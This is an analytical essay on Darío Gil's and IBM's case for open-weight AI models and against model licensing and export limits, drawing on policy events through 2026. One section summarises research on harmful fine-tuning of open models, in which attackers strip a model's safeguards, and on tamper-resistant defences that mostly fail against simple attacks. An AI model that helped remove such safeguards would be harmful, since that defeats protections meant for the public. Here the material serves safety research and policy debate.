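# Darío Gil's case for open AI models and against closed development and licensing

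## Who Gil is and where he has argued for open AI

Darío Gil is an engineer who directed IBM Research and is now Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy. At IBM he argued that AI should be developed through open collaboration among many institutions, not by a few secretive companies, because it would then be safer, easier to trust and less concentrated. In the same years IBM opposed licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI models. The two positions are compatible, but neither implies the other, since a licensed developer could still publish its models and a company that opposes licences could keep all of its models private.

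### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Much of the argument is about a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's output is good enough. The American company Arcee AI has built a large model with 400 billion weights, according to the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*. Once training ends, the weights are an ordinary file. Anyone with a copy and the computers to run it can use the model and can change it by fine-tuning, which is further training that alters its skills or behaviour.

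In July 2026, Arcee and the Department of Energy announced Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific research. It would be a closed model if they kept the weights on their own machines and let outsiders send in questions over the internet. Users would see only the answers, and the developers could refuse a request, change the model or switch it off.

Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes the planned model as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights. A university could run it on its own computers, fine-tune it on its own data and keep the same version for ten years. Laboratories would like it that nobody could take their copy back, but this also worries critics.

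For an AI model to be open source, its developer must release the weights, along with enough code and information about the training data, and grant enough legal rights, for others to study, change and share the model. Computer scientists disagree about how much is enough, as O'Brien (2023) noted in an Associated Press report, *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*. The release of Genesis-Science-1 will include the weights, a technical report, and public workbench and demonstration materials. But the Department of Energy (2026) lets each organisation that contributes training material specify how others may handle it. So the weights could be public while some of the training data is not, and whether the model counts as open source would depend on whose definition one used.

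### From IBM Research to the AI Alliance

Gil first came to the United States from Spain as a teenage exchange student. He did his graduate work at MIT, became an expert in nanotechnology and then spent 22 years in private industry. The achievement he chose to describe to the Senate in *Testimony of Dr. Darío Gil* (Gil, 2025) dates from May 2016, when he and his IBM team put a quantum computer on the cloud for outsiders to use, the first of its kind. This was a form of openness that let people run programs on the machine, which is different from giving them the machine itself or, in the case of an AI model, its weights.

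The rest of his career has also involved collaboration between institutions. In *The Currency of Power Is Increasingly Becoming Science and Technology*, Galvin introduced him as an advocate of collaborative research who co-chaired the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and helped found the International Science Reserve, a network of open scientific communities that prepares for global emergencies. He also sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. By April 2025 he was chairman of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, and had served on the board for five years.

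Gil's public case for open AI began with a crisis at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company rehired him about four days later. On 5 December IBM and Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched the AI Alliance, a coalition for open development. The same morning Fortune published Gil's article *The future of AI is too important to be decided behind closed doors* (2023), which opens with the Altman affair and presents it as the result of a technology depending on a handful of personalities and institutions. IBM had been recruiting members for the coalition for six months by then, so the affair was not the reason for it.

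More than 40 organisations joined at the start. Gil's list includes universities (Berkeley, ETH, the University of Tokyo), start-ups such as Hugging Face and Anyscale, and the companies AMD, Intel, Dell, Oracle and Sony. CERN, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Cleveland Clinic joined as scientific collaborators. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did not join. O'Brien described them as the rival, closed camp and reported that they had already formed their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, with the AI company Anthropic.

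The alliance promised to pool computing, data, tools and talent. It would build and support open software, models and tools, help students, developers and scientists use them, and make the case for open innovation to business leaders, regulators and the public. Gil and IBM use "open innovation" broadly to mean developing AI through shared research, code, models and tools across many institutions. Gil did not require members to publish their own models, and his article mentioned neither weights nor licensing. A hospital or a particle physics laboratory could agree to all of this without taking a view on whether the weights of the most powerful models should be on the internet. The long membership list is therefore good evidence of support for shared research, but rather poor evidence of support for anything more specific.

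Gil made his case in four main places. On launch day, he made it in the Fortune article and in an interview with the Associated Press, where he said that the open camp wanted AI that was not "locked in a barrel". He also made it in his keynote at Think 2024, IBM's own conference, and at a 2024 summit organised by The Information, a technology news outlet. He was an IBM senior vice president each time, and IBM had something to gain. It had backed the open-source operating system Linux in the 1990s, and O'Brien observed that the quarrel over open AI was partly about safety and partly about who would profit.

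### In government: open science, with a limit

President Trump nominated Gil as Under Secretary for Science in 2025. The office is the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences and supports all 17 national laboratories, according to the Council on Competitiveness' *Hon. Darío Gil*. At his confirmation hearing on 10 April 2025, Gil gave his "total commitment" to the importance of open science across the laboratories, as recorded in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' transcript, *Griffith and Gil Nominations* (2026).

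Senator Martin Heinrich had asked about staffing and research capabilities for open science, which even the nuclear weapons laboratories do alongside their secret work. Gil valued it for recruitment. The director of Sandia National Laboratory had told him that open science took a small fraction of the budget but was almost the most important part, because it attracted and kept the people the weapons work needed. Gil did not mention AI models, so his answer is limited evidence of his views on them. When the chairman, Mike Lee, asked about Chinese theft of research, Gil was just as firm about protecting the most sensitive technology.

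His written answers in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Questions for the Record Submitted to Dr. Dario Gil* (2025) are more relevant to open AI. Heinrich asked how the country could both invest in basic AI technology and improve competition. Gil recommended research, "open infrastructure" and partnerships, which he said would protect against consolidation and foreign exploitation. His concern about consolidation also appears in the Fortune article, but the concern about foreign exploitation is new.

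Senator Ron Wyden then asked whether the discoveries of taxpayer-funded AI research should be public. Gil answered that laboratory research should stay broadly available where it drives innovation, spurs competition and makes the most of public money, but that research tied to "critical technologies" needs protection from adversaries such as China. He said the department must also safeguard sensitive data and enforce export controls. He did not say whether the weights of a capable AI model should be available or protected, which is the main question in the dispute over open models.

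When Senator Steve Daines brought up DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, Gil replied that America could not cede leadership to regimes that do not share its "commitment to openness, security and responsible use". Gil can hardly have meant open weights by "openness", because DeepSeek had published the weights of its leading models, while OpenAI and Anthropic had not published theirs.

Neither licensing nor model weights came up at the hearing or in the written answers. The senators did not ask about them, so their absence is little evidence of what he thinks.

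### The Genesis Mission and the "internet of science"

Most of what Gil has said about AI in office concerns the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and Gil directs it. He explained it to the House science committee on 10 December 2025 in his written testimony, *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil* (Gil, 2025). The programme is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, AI systems and future quantum computers with their scientific instruments and data in a single platform. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade. By October 2026 its first-year portfolio had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026).

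Openness in this testimony means shared data and shared machines. Gil speaks of secure ways to share data "across thousands of scientists", and of bringing universities, companies, philanthropy and government together. He does not mention open models, weights or licensing. He chose the topics himself this time, so the omission is slightly more significant than the one in April, though a statement written to explain a new programme is not an obvious place to discuss open models or licensing.

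His favourite phrase for the project is an "internet of science". He used it in February 2026 at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, where he also said that "everybody's invited, everybody can participate", as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). SCSP's *America’s Next Discovery Engine*, an account of a later summit, explains that he means a national platform that links the country's best computing to the scientists who need it, and on which AI agents can carry out long chains of research work across disciplines. He was still promoting the idea in November 2026, a year after the launch, in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. An internet of science could run entirely on closed models and, like the quantum computer of 2016, would let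 researchers use something they do not hold.

He has a better example for open data. In June 2026 he told Nuwer (2026), in *Darío Gil*, that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, depends on the Protein Data Bank, an archive that Brookhaven National Laboratory helped to set up in 1971. Over 50 years, scientists around the world worked out roughly 200,000 protein structures by experiment. AI systems trained on those results took the number past 200 million in a few years. The example strongly supports open data but does little to support open weights, since Google DeepMind was able to build AlphaFold because it could train on other people's published results.

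### Closed partners and open models

Gil now works with the companies he opposed in 2023. Broadband Breakfast listed Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the department's partners on Genesis, along with the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia. Gil told the House committee, with evident approval, that OpenAI had installed one of the world's most powerful models in the classified systems of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of his department responsible for nuclear weapons. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, AMD and others contributed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis consortium in October 2026.

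That does not necessarily mean Gil has changed his mind. In 2023 he objected that a few closed companies might end up controlling AI, and a research programme can buy from such companies without wanting them in control. Genesis also needs computing on a scale that few others can supply. Still, relying on these companies so heavily does nothing by itself to reduce their power over AI.

The department has also been recruiting open-model companies. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the department took on Reflection AI in May 2026 as a model provider for the national laboratories. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, said that "you can't do scientific discovery on a closed model", because scientists need to take a model apart to understand and customise it. Laskin has a commercial interest in putting the point this strongly, and the laboratories' own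 use of closed models is evidence against his claim. When he made it, his company had not yet released a frontier open-weight model to the public. Meta, co-founder of the AI Alliance, announced in July that its models were being used in the first Genesis projects.

With Genesis-Science-1, the department is going beyond using open-weight models and helping to make one. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched a wider Genesis Open Models Initiative around it and invited companies, universities and research institutions to contribute models, scientific data and fine-tuning work. The department argues that a laboratory may need to run a model in its own facilities, preserve one version for years, adapt it to a narrow field and avoid permanent dependence on an outside supplier. It adds that open weights do not remove the need for permissions, testing, isolated environments and audit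 logs, which the institution running the model has to provide itself.

In his statement for the project, which the Department of Energy published, Gil calls Genesis-Science-1 "an open model" that learns from what the laboratories do and has to satisfy the researchers there. This is his clearest endorsement of an open model while in office. But he was endorsing a single model, built for science under his department's supervision, and did not say whether developers in general should be free to publish their weights.

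In June 2026, Gil said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that Washington should take a "much more proactive" stance on AI. He seems to have meant that government should help to build the technology early, though out of context the remark could be read as a call for regulation. The profile presents it alongside his plans for Genesis, for more research money from Congress and for a law to make the programme permanent. It includes nothing from him on licences or weights.

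## How openness is supposed to make AI safer, more trusted and less concentrated

Gil argues that outsiders can find and fix faults in open AI models, that businesses can trust these models because they know what is in them, and that no small group of companies can control them.

### Safety: more people looking for faults

Gil made the safety claim most strongly at the 2024 South by Southwest festival. When an interviewer raised the view that closed AI is safer, he called it "patently false", according to Futurum Group's *Why the Future of AI Should be Open*. He said that complex systems become safer when many talented people can study them and find and fix problems, whereas a closed developer just asks the public to trust someone behind the scenes. He made a nearly as strong claim in his earlier Fortune article, writing that better safety and governance "can only be done" through an open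 community.

Gil compares open AI models to open-source software such as Linux, whose source code any programmer can read. If a programmer forgets to limit password attempts on a login page, a stranger can find the mistake, correct it and send the correction to the people who maintain the program. They check and publish it, and users install it.

Weights are much harder to inspect than source code. Nobody wrote them by hand, and if a model tends to recommend the wrong dose of a medicine, no single number among the billions is responsible. An outsider who has the weights can still run the model millions of times without permission, watch the calculations inside it, or fine-tune it and see what changes. These experiments can reveal a fault without showing how to fix it. Fixing it usually requires more training, which can disturb behaviour that was fine before, and two groups cannot combine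 their fixes as easily as two programmers can.

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have tried to make that last step easier by launching InstructLab, a set of tools for adding skills to a model a little at a time. In IBM Research's *The future of AI is open* (2024), Gil reported that teaching IBM's models to translate the old programming language COBOL into Java had taken 14 rounds of fine-tuning over nine months, and that InstructLab got better results with one round in a week. This is an encouraging sign that models can be improved faster, but translating COBOL is a different problem from removing a dangerous behaviour.

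Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who chairs the companies Anyscale and Databricks, was interviewed alongside Gil and agreed that openness is the best route to safe AI. But he warned that analogies with earlier software can be dangerous. His Berkeley colleagues could build Spark, a program for processing large amounts of data, with the resources they had, but universities lack the data and computers to train a large model. He also wanted developers to publish their training data and algorithms as well as their weights, so that outsiders could trace a problem to its source, but most open-weight developers do not.

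The main objection to Gil is that the developer of a closed model can correct it for every user at once, while old copies of an open model stay in use. In Gil's favour, a closed developer will correct only the faults it knows about and chooses to fix. Both points seem right, so openness makes faults easier to find but harder to remove from every copy.

A developer can publish a model's weights without having looked for faults itself. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. Only four had tested their main model's risks before release and reported the results with it: IBM and AI21 Labs, which publish that model's weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which do not. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta published weights but no such results, which left the testing to outsiders.

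IBM still makes Gil's argument. Thomas (2026), who runs IBM's software business, wrote *Open Source, After Mythos* in response to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws at a level few human experts match. Anthropic gave the model first to selected defenders. Thomas argued that scrutiny improves security more often than concealment does, and that a few companies should not be the only ones to understand such systems. He relied on the history of software and did not compare open and closed models. His example also counts against his argument, since defenders can use a closed model to repair open code.

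### IBM's example: "Self-Destructing Models"

IBM, not Gil, gave a more specific example in its advice to the Trump administration, *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). It cited research on "self-destructing models", which resist harmful fine-tuning, and claimed that the work was "only possible" with open weights for "cutting-edge models".

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted a model that would stay useful for one task and be useless for another. The model had to identify people's professions from their professional biographies, and they tried to stop anyone from fine-tuning it to identify gender. Identifying gender stood in for more dangerous uses, such as a government picking out members of a minority. They replaced the pronouns in the biographies with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a model with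 random weights could learn to identify gender from ten examples.

At each training step, a simulated attacker fine-tuned the model to identify gender. The training procedure then adjusted the original weights to make that fine-tuning less effective, while keeping the model good at identifying professions. The researchers ran 50,000 of these steps.

They measured success by comparing the attacker's best result when starting from the protected model with the best result when starting from random weights, using the same amount of data. If the protected model gives no better result, the attacker gains nothing by downloading it. The difference was close to zero for every amount of data they tried, even though the attacker could test 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings. An older method, which removed information about gender without rehearsing an attack, had no apparent effect.

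The researchers needed the model's weights because nobody can retrain a model in this way by sending it questions. But they used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to save on computing. The study therefore supports giving safety researchers some open weights, but provides very little evidence about whether companies should publish their most capable models. Henderson and colleagues also wrote that unrestricted release "comes at some cost to safety", which IBM did not mention.

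They acknowledged that a developer has to know the harmful task in advance and collect data on it, and that they had tested only one small model on one pair of tasks. Later researchers tried similar protections on larger models. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), most simulated attackers removed the earlier safeguards. A new method did better, but its strength varied with the type of fine-tuning.

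Researchers then had trouble comparing such methods because each study used different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models. According to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), current safeguards improve basic safety but do not remove the harmful knowledge that models acquire in training. As Gil would expect, outsiders with access to weights found these weaknesses, but they have not yet found a dependable fix.

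### Trust: knowing what is in the model

Gil directs his argument about trust at businesses. In his Think 2024 keynote, he estimated that less than 1% of companies' data was in AI models, and he urged companies to add theirs to a model they own and control. Before they do, he said, "we've got to know what is in it and how it works". In sponsored coverage of its summit, The Information quoted him as saying that a model mixed with a company's "crown-jewel data" had better be open source, transparent and indemnified. Indemnified means the supplier covers the customer's losses if someone sues over the model.

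Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model on its claims files. Fine-tuning changes the weights that already hold what the model learned earlier, so the insurer cannot later separate its own material from the developer's. If the developer used pirated books or biased records, the insurer may take on the legal risk and the bias. It has good reason to ask about the developer's training data first, and it also has reason to want its own copy of the weights.

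However, the insurer could keep its files in a separate database that the model draws on before answering. This would keep its data out of the weights and make it easier to change models. Gil's argument is weaker for companies that work this way, although they would still care about biased answers. A closed supplier can also offer an indemnity, since an indemnity is a contract term.

IBM responded to the demand for trust by releasing 18 of its Granite models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. The licence does not require IBM to disclose its training data. IBM made that decision separately, and the Stanford-led index is the best check on how much it disclosed.

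Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's three editions, against an average of 41. Cox, IBM's vice president for AI models, noted in *Open Source Wins* that IBM finished 23 points ahead of second place. He is right, but second place went to Writer, a company that keeps the weights of its main model closed.

The five open-weight developers average about 50 points and the eight closed ones about 35. Without IBM, the open average falls to about 39, so one company accounts for most of the gap. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both publish their weights.

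The difference is clearest in training data. The index includes five questions about it, covering its size, languages, subject matter, availability to outsiders and whether others could reproduce it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned one point, for size. From these disclosures, a company that downloads one of their models can learn how much data was used to train it, but not what the data was.

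IBM earned all five points, but even its customers cannot inspect everything. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM names its datasets and the companies that license data to it, but it does not release the full training data. Only employees of Red Hat and an outside auditor have direct access. Some of the data came from other companies' models, including Mistral's Mixtral. Mistral scored zero on all 34 questions about how it built its own main model, so a customer could trace Granite's origins only part of the way.

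Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose more when they sell to other businesses, because those customers take on a model's risks and want assurances. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses. This is good evidence for Gil's view that businesses need to know what is in a model, but weaker evidence for open weights, since Writer's customers get much of the same information without them.

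Soon after the AI Alliance launched, Wai Chee Dimock made a related criticism in Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call*, arguing that companies demanding openness must be open about their own practices. She pointed to the pay and conditions of Meta's content moderators in Kenya, and to an image generator that Meta had trained on 1.1 billion Facebook and Instagram photos. She also criticized IBM for freezing hiring for office jobs that it expected AI to take over.

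The criticism applies better to Meta than to IBM. A hiring freeze may be objectionable, but it is not secrecy about a model. By 2025 IBM was also disclosing the energy and water used in training, which is the sort of information Dimock wanted. Meta's transparency score, meanwhile, had roughly halved in a year. Even Dimock thought that Meta's Llama, which outsiders could inspect, might turn out less unsafe than OpenAI's closed models.

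### Concentration: who can build and who can use

When the Alliance launched, The Decoder quoted Gil as saying that anyone who expected "two, three or five institutions" to determine the future of AI was mistaken. He had sounded less sure three weeks earlier in Smart Talks with IBM's *Generative AI* (2023), a podcast episode that IBM paid for. He told the journalist Malcolm Gladwell that access to AI would be fairly universal but that its creators might be "quite concentrated". He said that building a leading model took thousands of scientists and engineers and a lot of computing and data.

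The two statements are compatible if a few companies can build models without controlling what everyone else does with them. Open weights help because one developer pays for the training and others start from the finished model. IBM told Wan and colleagues that Granite 3 8B, a fairly small model, cost about $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for finding good training settings, the final training run and later training. A start-up that downloads the model pays only to adapt and run it, and IBM can't raise the price later.

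Open weights also give customers more suppliers. The five open-weight developers in the 2025 index come from the United States, China and Israel. Customers who dislike a closed service's terms can switch to one of these developers if its model is good enough for the job.

But the start-up still depends on another developer to pay for the next model, and that developer may not publish it. Mistral released Mixtral's weights but withheld those of Medium 3, its main model in the 2025 index. The cost of the largest models is also hard to judge. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost, and the developers thought to use the most computing were the most secretive about how much they used.

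Chips and data centres are another problem. All six established technology companies in the index train on their own computers, while AI21 Labs and Writer rent theirs from cloud providers that include Amazon and Google. AI21 Labs still needs a large company's machines even though it publishes its weights. Even the federal government's Genesis programme relies partly on computing credits from such companies.

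Gil and IBM have proposed remedies besides releasing model weights. Gil wanted the Alliance to develop open software that would run on chips from several makers, so that AMD and Intel could compete more easily. In its 2025 advice, IBM called for publicly funded computing for researchers. Fortune (2023) reported that IBM had committed about $100 million to university AI research over five years. That is about $20 million a year, or the cost of two models like Granite 3 8B. Split among several universities, the money is useful for research but far too little to make them serious competitors to the largest developers.

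Open weights therefore spread the use and adaptation of AI more than the ability to build it. Gil made roughly this prediction to Gladwell, but he suggests a larger benefit in his speeches about the Alliance.

### IBM's commercial interest

IBM stands to gain if models become cheap and widely available, because clients that pay less for a model have more to spend on help with using it. Thomas wrote that open systems move value towards work such as implementation, reliability and expertise in a particular field, rather than destroying it. IBM sells this work. Gil told Gladwell that IBM's consulting arm had more than 150,000 employees, compared with about 3,500 scientists in its research division.

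Closed developers have the opposite incentive. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged "near-term and commercial incentives against open source" in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023). Since both sides have a financial interest, that interest alone is no reason to reject either side's argument.

IBM's interest is a good reason to check its evidence. Its description of the research on self-destructing models was misleading because the experiment used a miniature model. IBM's transparency score is more reliable because outside researchers wrote the questions and marked the answers.

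## Why IBM opposed licences and limits on model weights

In his Fortune article, Gil warned that a few closed companies could gain "consolidated control" of AI, but he did not propose a law to stop them. When Fortune asked whom he meant by "a very small number of institutions", he answered only "You know who". The explicit case against licences and limits on weights comes from four of his colleagues at IBM: Arvind Krishna, the chief executive; Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy officer; Chris Padilla, who ran government affairs; and Joshua New of the IBM Policy Lab.

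Gil's work and theirs were closely connected. New published a post against licensing on 5 December 2023, the day Gil launched the AI Alliance. According to Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems*, one of the alliance's aims was to inform the public about "precision regulation", IBM's name for regulating particular uses of AI according to their risk rather than regulating the technology itself. Gil probably agreed with his employer, but the detailed arguments are IBM's.

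### Precision regulation

IBM settled on this policy before ChatGPT existed. Brody and Carville (2020), in *The next frontier in tech policy*, reported that the company wanted business and government to write standards against biased AI together. One fear was that an algorithm relying on old data about postcodes or mortgage rates would deny Black Americans fair access to housing. IBM also wanted companies to appoint AI ethics officials, assess how much harm a system could do and keep records so they could explain important decisions. Padilla gave the motive, saying that if companies just waited, governments would react to some event with "more of a prescriptive, top-down regulation".

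These proposals suit an organisation that makes decisions about people, but they offer much less protection against a stranger who downloads a model and uses it to attack a hospital's computers.

The disagreement over licences became public in May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. Montgomery, testifying alongside him, opposed the idea and asked Congress to regulate particular uses instead. That October, Krishna set out IBM's position in *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (Inquirer Business, 2023), arguing that governments should regulate high-risk uses rather than algorithms, hold both the creators and the deployers of AI accountable, and support open innovation instead of a licensing regime.

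In advice sent to the Trump administration in February 2025 and signed by Montgomery, IBM argued that future export controls should cover hardware but not model weights or software. IBM also wanted Congress to override the growing number of state AI laws and not to require outside audits. Companies would instead assess their high-risk systems voluntarily and be open about their own testing. IBM did accept some firmer rules, such as a list of prohibited uses and a requirement that developers disclose which datasets they had used.

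The voluntary assessments are a weak point of IBM's 2025 proposal. Brody and Carville had described IBM's aim in 2020 as rules that might be stricter than industry alone would produce. Under the 2025 proposal, companies could choose not to assess their systems, although they would still have to obey existing laws against discrimination and fraud.

### How a licence could protect the leaders

Krishna argued that licensing would raise costs, hinder innovation, put small and open-source developers at a disadvantage and "cement the market power of a few players". Small developers would be at a disadvantage because much of the cost of a licence doesn't depend on the size of the applicant. If tests, lawyers and delays came to $5 million a model, a licence would add 50% to the cost of a $10 million model but only 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion one.

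Licensing would also be a problem for open developers because other people fine-tune their models and publish the results. If every altered version needed its own licence, a university group with no sales to cover the cost would probably not apply for one.

Padilla went further and accused IBM's rivals of wanting this outcome. He told O'Brien that raising fears about open source was "sort of a classic regulatory capture approach", in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. He compared the campaign to Microsoft's long resistance to open-source programs that competed with Windows and Office. But he offered no direct evidence of motive, and a company can profit from a rule that the public needs.

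Microsoft has since changed sides, at least on this question. In July 2026 it and IBM backed an open letter against banning open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Nvidia, for example, gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips.

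Whether licensing would hurt small developers depends mostly on which models need a licence. Altman's threshold was meant for the most capable ones, so it should have exempted a small model like IBM's Granite. But open developers would soon have models above any fixed threshold. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, noted that even sceptics thought it "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026.

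If the government kept raising the threshold as models improved, only the leading developers would need licences. That probably wouldn't protect them from much smaller competitors, but it might protect them from a serious challenger, which would have to apply for a licence just as its models became good enough to compete.

### One model, two users

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a capable model. A bank uses the model to decide who gets a loan, while an anonymous criminal downloads the same weights to write fraudulent emails and look for flaws in a hospital's software.

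IBM's approach works well for bank lending. Refusing a loan is the sort of "consequential decision" IBM wants regulators to focus on. The regulator knows who the bank is, can demand its records, can check whether it turns down similar applicants at different rates, and can fine it. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, Krishna said that banking regulators had never treated AI as a different technology and "were always going to regulate the use case".

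A licence for the model would add little here, because officials who test it before release cannot know what data the bank will feed into it or how the bank will use its answers. A model could pass every test for dangerous knowledge and still help a bank discriminate.

Criminals are a much harder case for IBM because they will not assess their own impact or tell their victims that they are dealing with AI. In the October 2025 Axios interview *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, Krishna said that existing laws on mail fraud and consumer protection could catch anyone who deliberately misuses AI. That is true if the police can find the person. If a criminal lives abroad and hides his identity, nobody stops him from using the model illegally, and a hospital's systems may be down before anyone starts to investigate.

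Under licensing, the government deals with the developer, who is easy to find, before a criminal can get the model's weights. It could refuse permission to publish the weights and allow only a hosted service, where the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. But then a bank could not run its own copy, and the criminal might download a similar model from another country.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks a ban on dangerous weights could still do a lot of good. American law can reach the websites that host models, such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies that rent out computers to run them, so most people would find a banned model hard to get. He concedes that the law cannot easily reach facilities and companies abroad, and wants an agreement with China to deal with them.

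IBM could reply that a criminal gains little from an open model because other tools would help him just as much, and it cited a RAND study of biological attacks to support this. It could also cite Krishna's rule that creators of AI should be accountable. His example was a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud, which is very different from a general model that a stranger misuses. If Krishna meant the rule to cover both, developers would have a strong reason to be careful before publishing a model. But the fear of lawsuits could then discourage small developers as much as a licence would, and Krishna did not explain where a developer's accountability would end.

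### The comparison with computer chips

In his 2023 article, Krishna defended precision regulation by comparing AI to semiconductors. "We have never licensed the invention of new chips," he wrote, adding that governments regulate when, where and how people use them. He is right about invention, since an engineer needs no permission to design a faster chip.

The second part leaves out the important fact that, by the time he wrote, the United States had for a year required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Whether a seller needs a licence depends largely on how powerful the chip is and where it is going, and the seller must get the licence before the buyer has done anything with the chip.

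In its 2025 advice, IBM asked the Commerce Department to clarify an exemption for exports of low processing power, so that sellers could use distributors as long as they knew who the final buyer was. It also suggested limiting how many GPUs, the chips that train and run most large models, certain countries could run together in one data centre or region. Such a limit would restrict the technology itself in advance because of what someone might do with it, even though IBM wrote on the same page that "we do not regulate the underlying tools".

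If governments treated models like chips, a company could train any model but would need a licence to send its most capable ones to certain countries. Publishing a model's weights makes them available in every country, so the rule would in effect forbid publishing the weights of those models. Krishna's comparison is a decent argument against licensing AI development, but it supports restrictions on release, which IBM opposes.

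IBM could answer, as Stout argues, that weights are too different from chips for the same controls to work, because weights can be copied endlessly at almost no cost and copies are already all over the world. He is right that controls are nearly useless once the weights are out. Before publication, however, a single company has the file, and the government can regulate that company fairly easily. IBM would also have to give up Krishna's comparison to make this argument.

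### What Washington did, 2023 to 2025

In his AI order of October 2023, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study open weights but did not restrict them. He cited both "substantial benefits to innovation" and the danger that users would remove a model's safeguards. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the results in July 2024.

IBM's 2025 advice quotes the agency as concluding that "government should not restrict the availability of open model weights". The agency recommended this only for the time being. It also recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks of the most capable open models, monitor them, and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access, if the evidence called for it. IBM left this out, which matters because IBM itself described the evidence on risk as poor and any conclusions about managing the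 risks as premature. Poor evidence supports holding off on restrictions while monitoring continues, as the agency proposed, but doesn't justify ruling them out.

According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Biden's last export rule, issued in January 2025, covered advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models but broadly excluded weights that developers had published. Open models were therefore already exempt when IBM asked the next administration a month later to keep export controls off weights, and IBM was asking for the same exemption for closed models.

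The Trump administration was friendlier still. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted open-source and open-weight models, wider access to computing power and the removal of regulations, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. IBM had asked for all of these, but it did not get the federal law overriding state rules. Krishna told Axios that October that he was sorry an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws had failed.

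### The 2026 order and the return of licences

The US government became much more concerned about AI after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

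Krishna welcomed the order the same day, and the next day he told Axios (2026) that the new framework was "the right one". In the part of the interview transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation*, he said the order had hit the "Goldilocks" spot. He wanted light guardrails that would let the government "come and intercede" when it had some evidence that something might be too dangerous.

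Krishna did not think the system was voluntary. "It's really hard to say no" to the president, he told Axios, and a company that did might be unable to sell to any federal agency. IBM sells to the government, so he had reason to take this threat seriously and perhaps to be polite about the order.

Krishna had changed his position since 2023 and was now willing to let officials examine a model itself before release, whatever its eventual use. This was only partly a reversal, because IBM had already conceded in 2025 that foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks, might one day need "novel regulatory approaches". Krishna still worried about the burden of regulation. He told Fox Business that security reviews would be fine if they took "a few days or a few weeks", but not if they grew into a "bloated bureaucracy".

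Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went much further. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the department required a licence for Anthropic to export Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers until 1 July. Krishna gave his interview before the department acted, so his praise for the order doesn't imply approval of the export controls.

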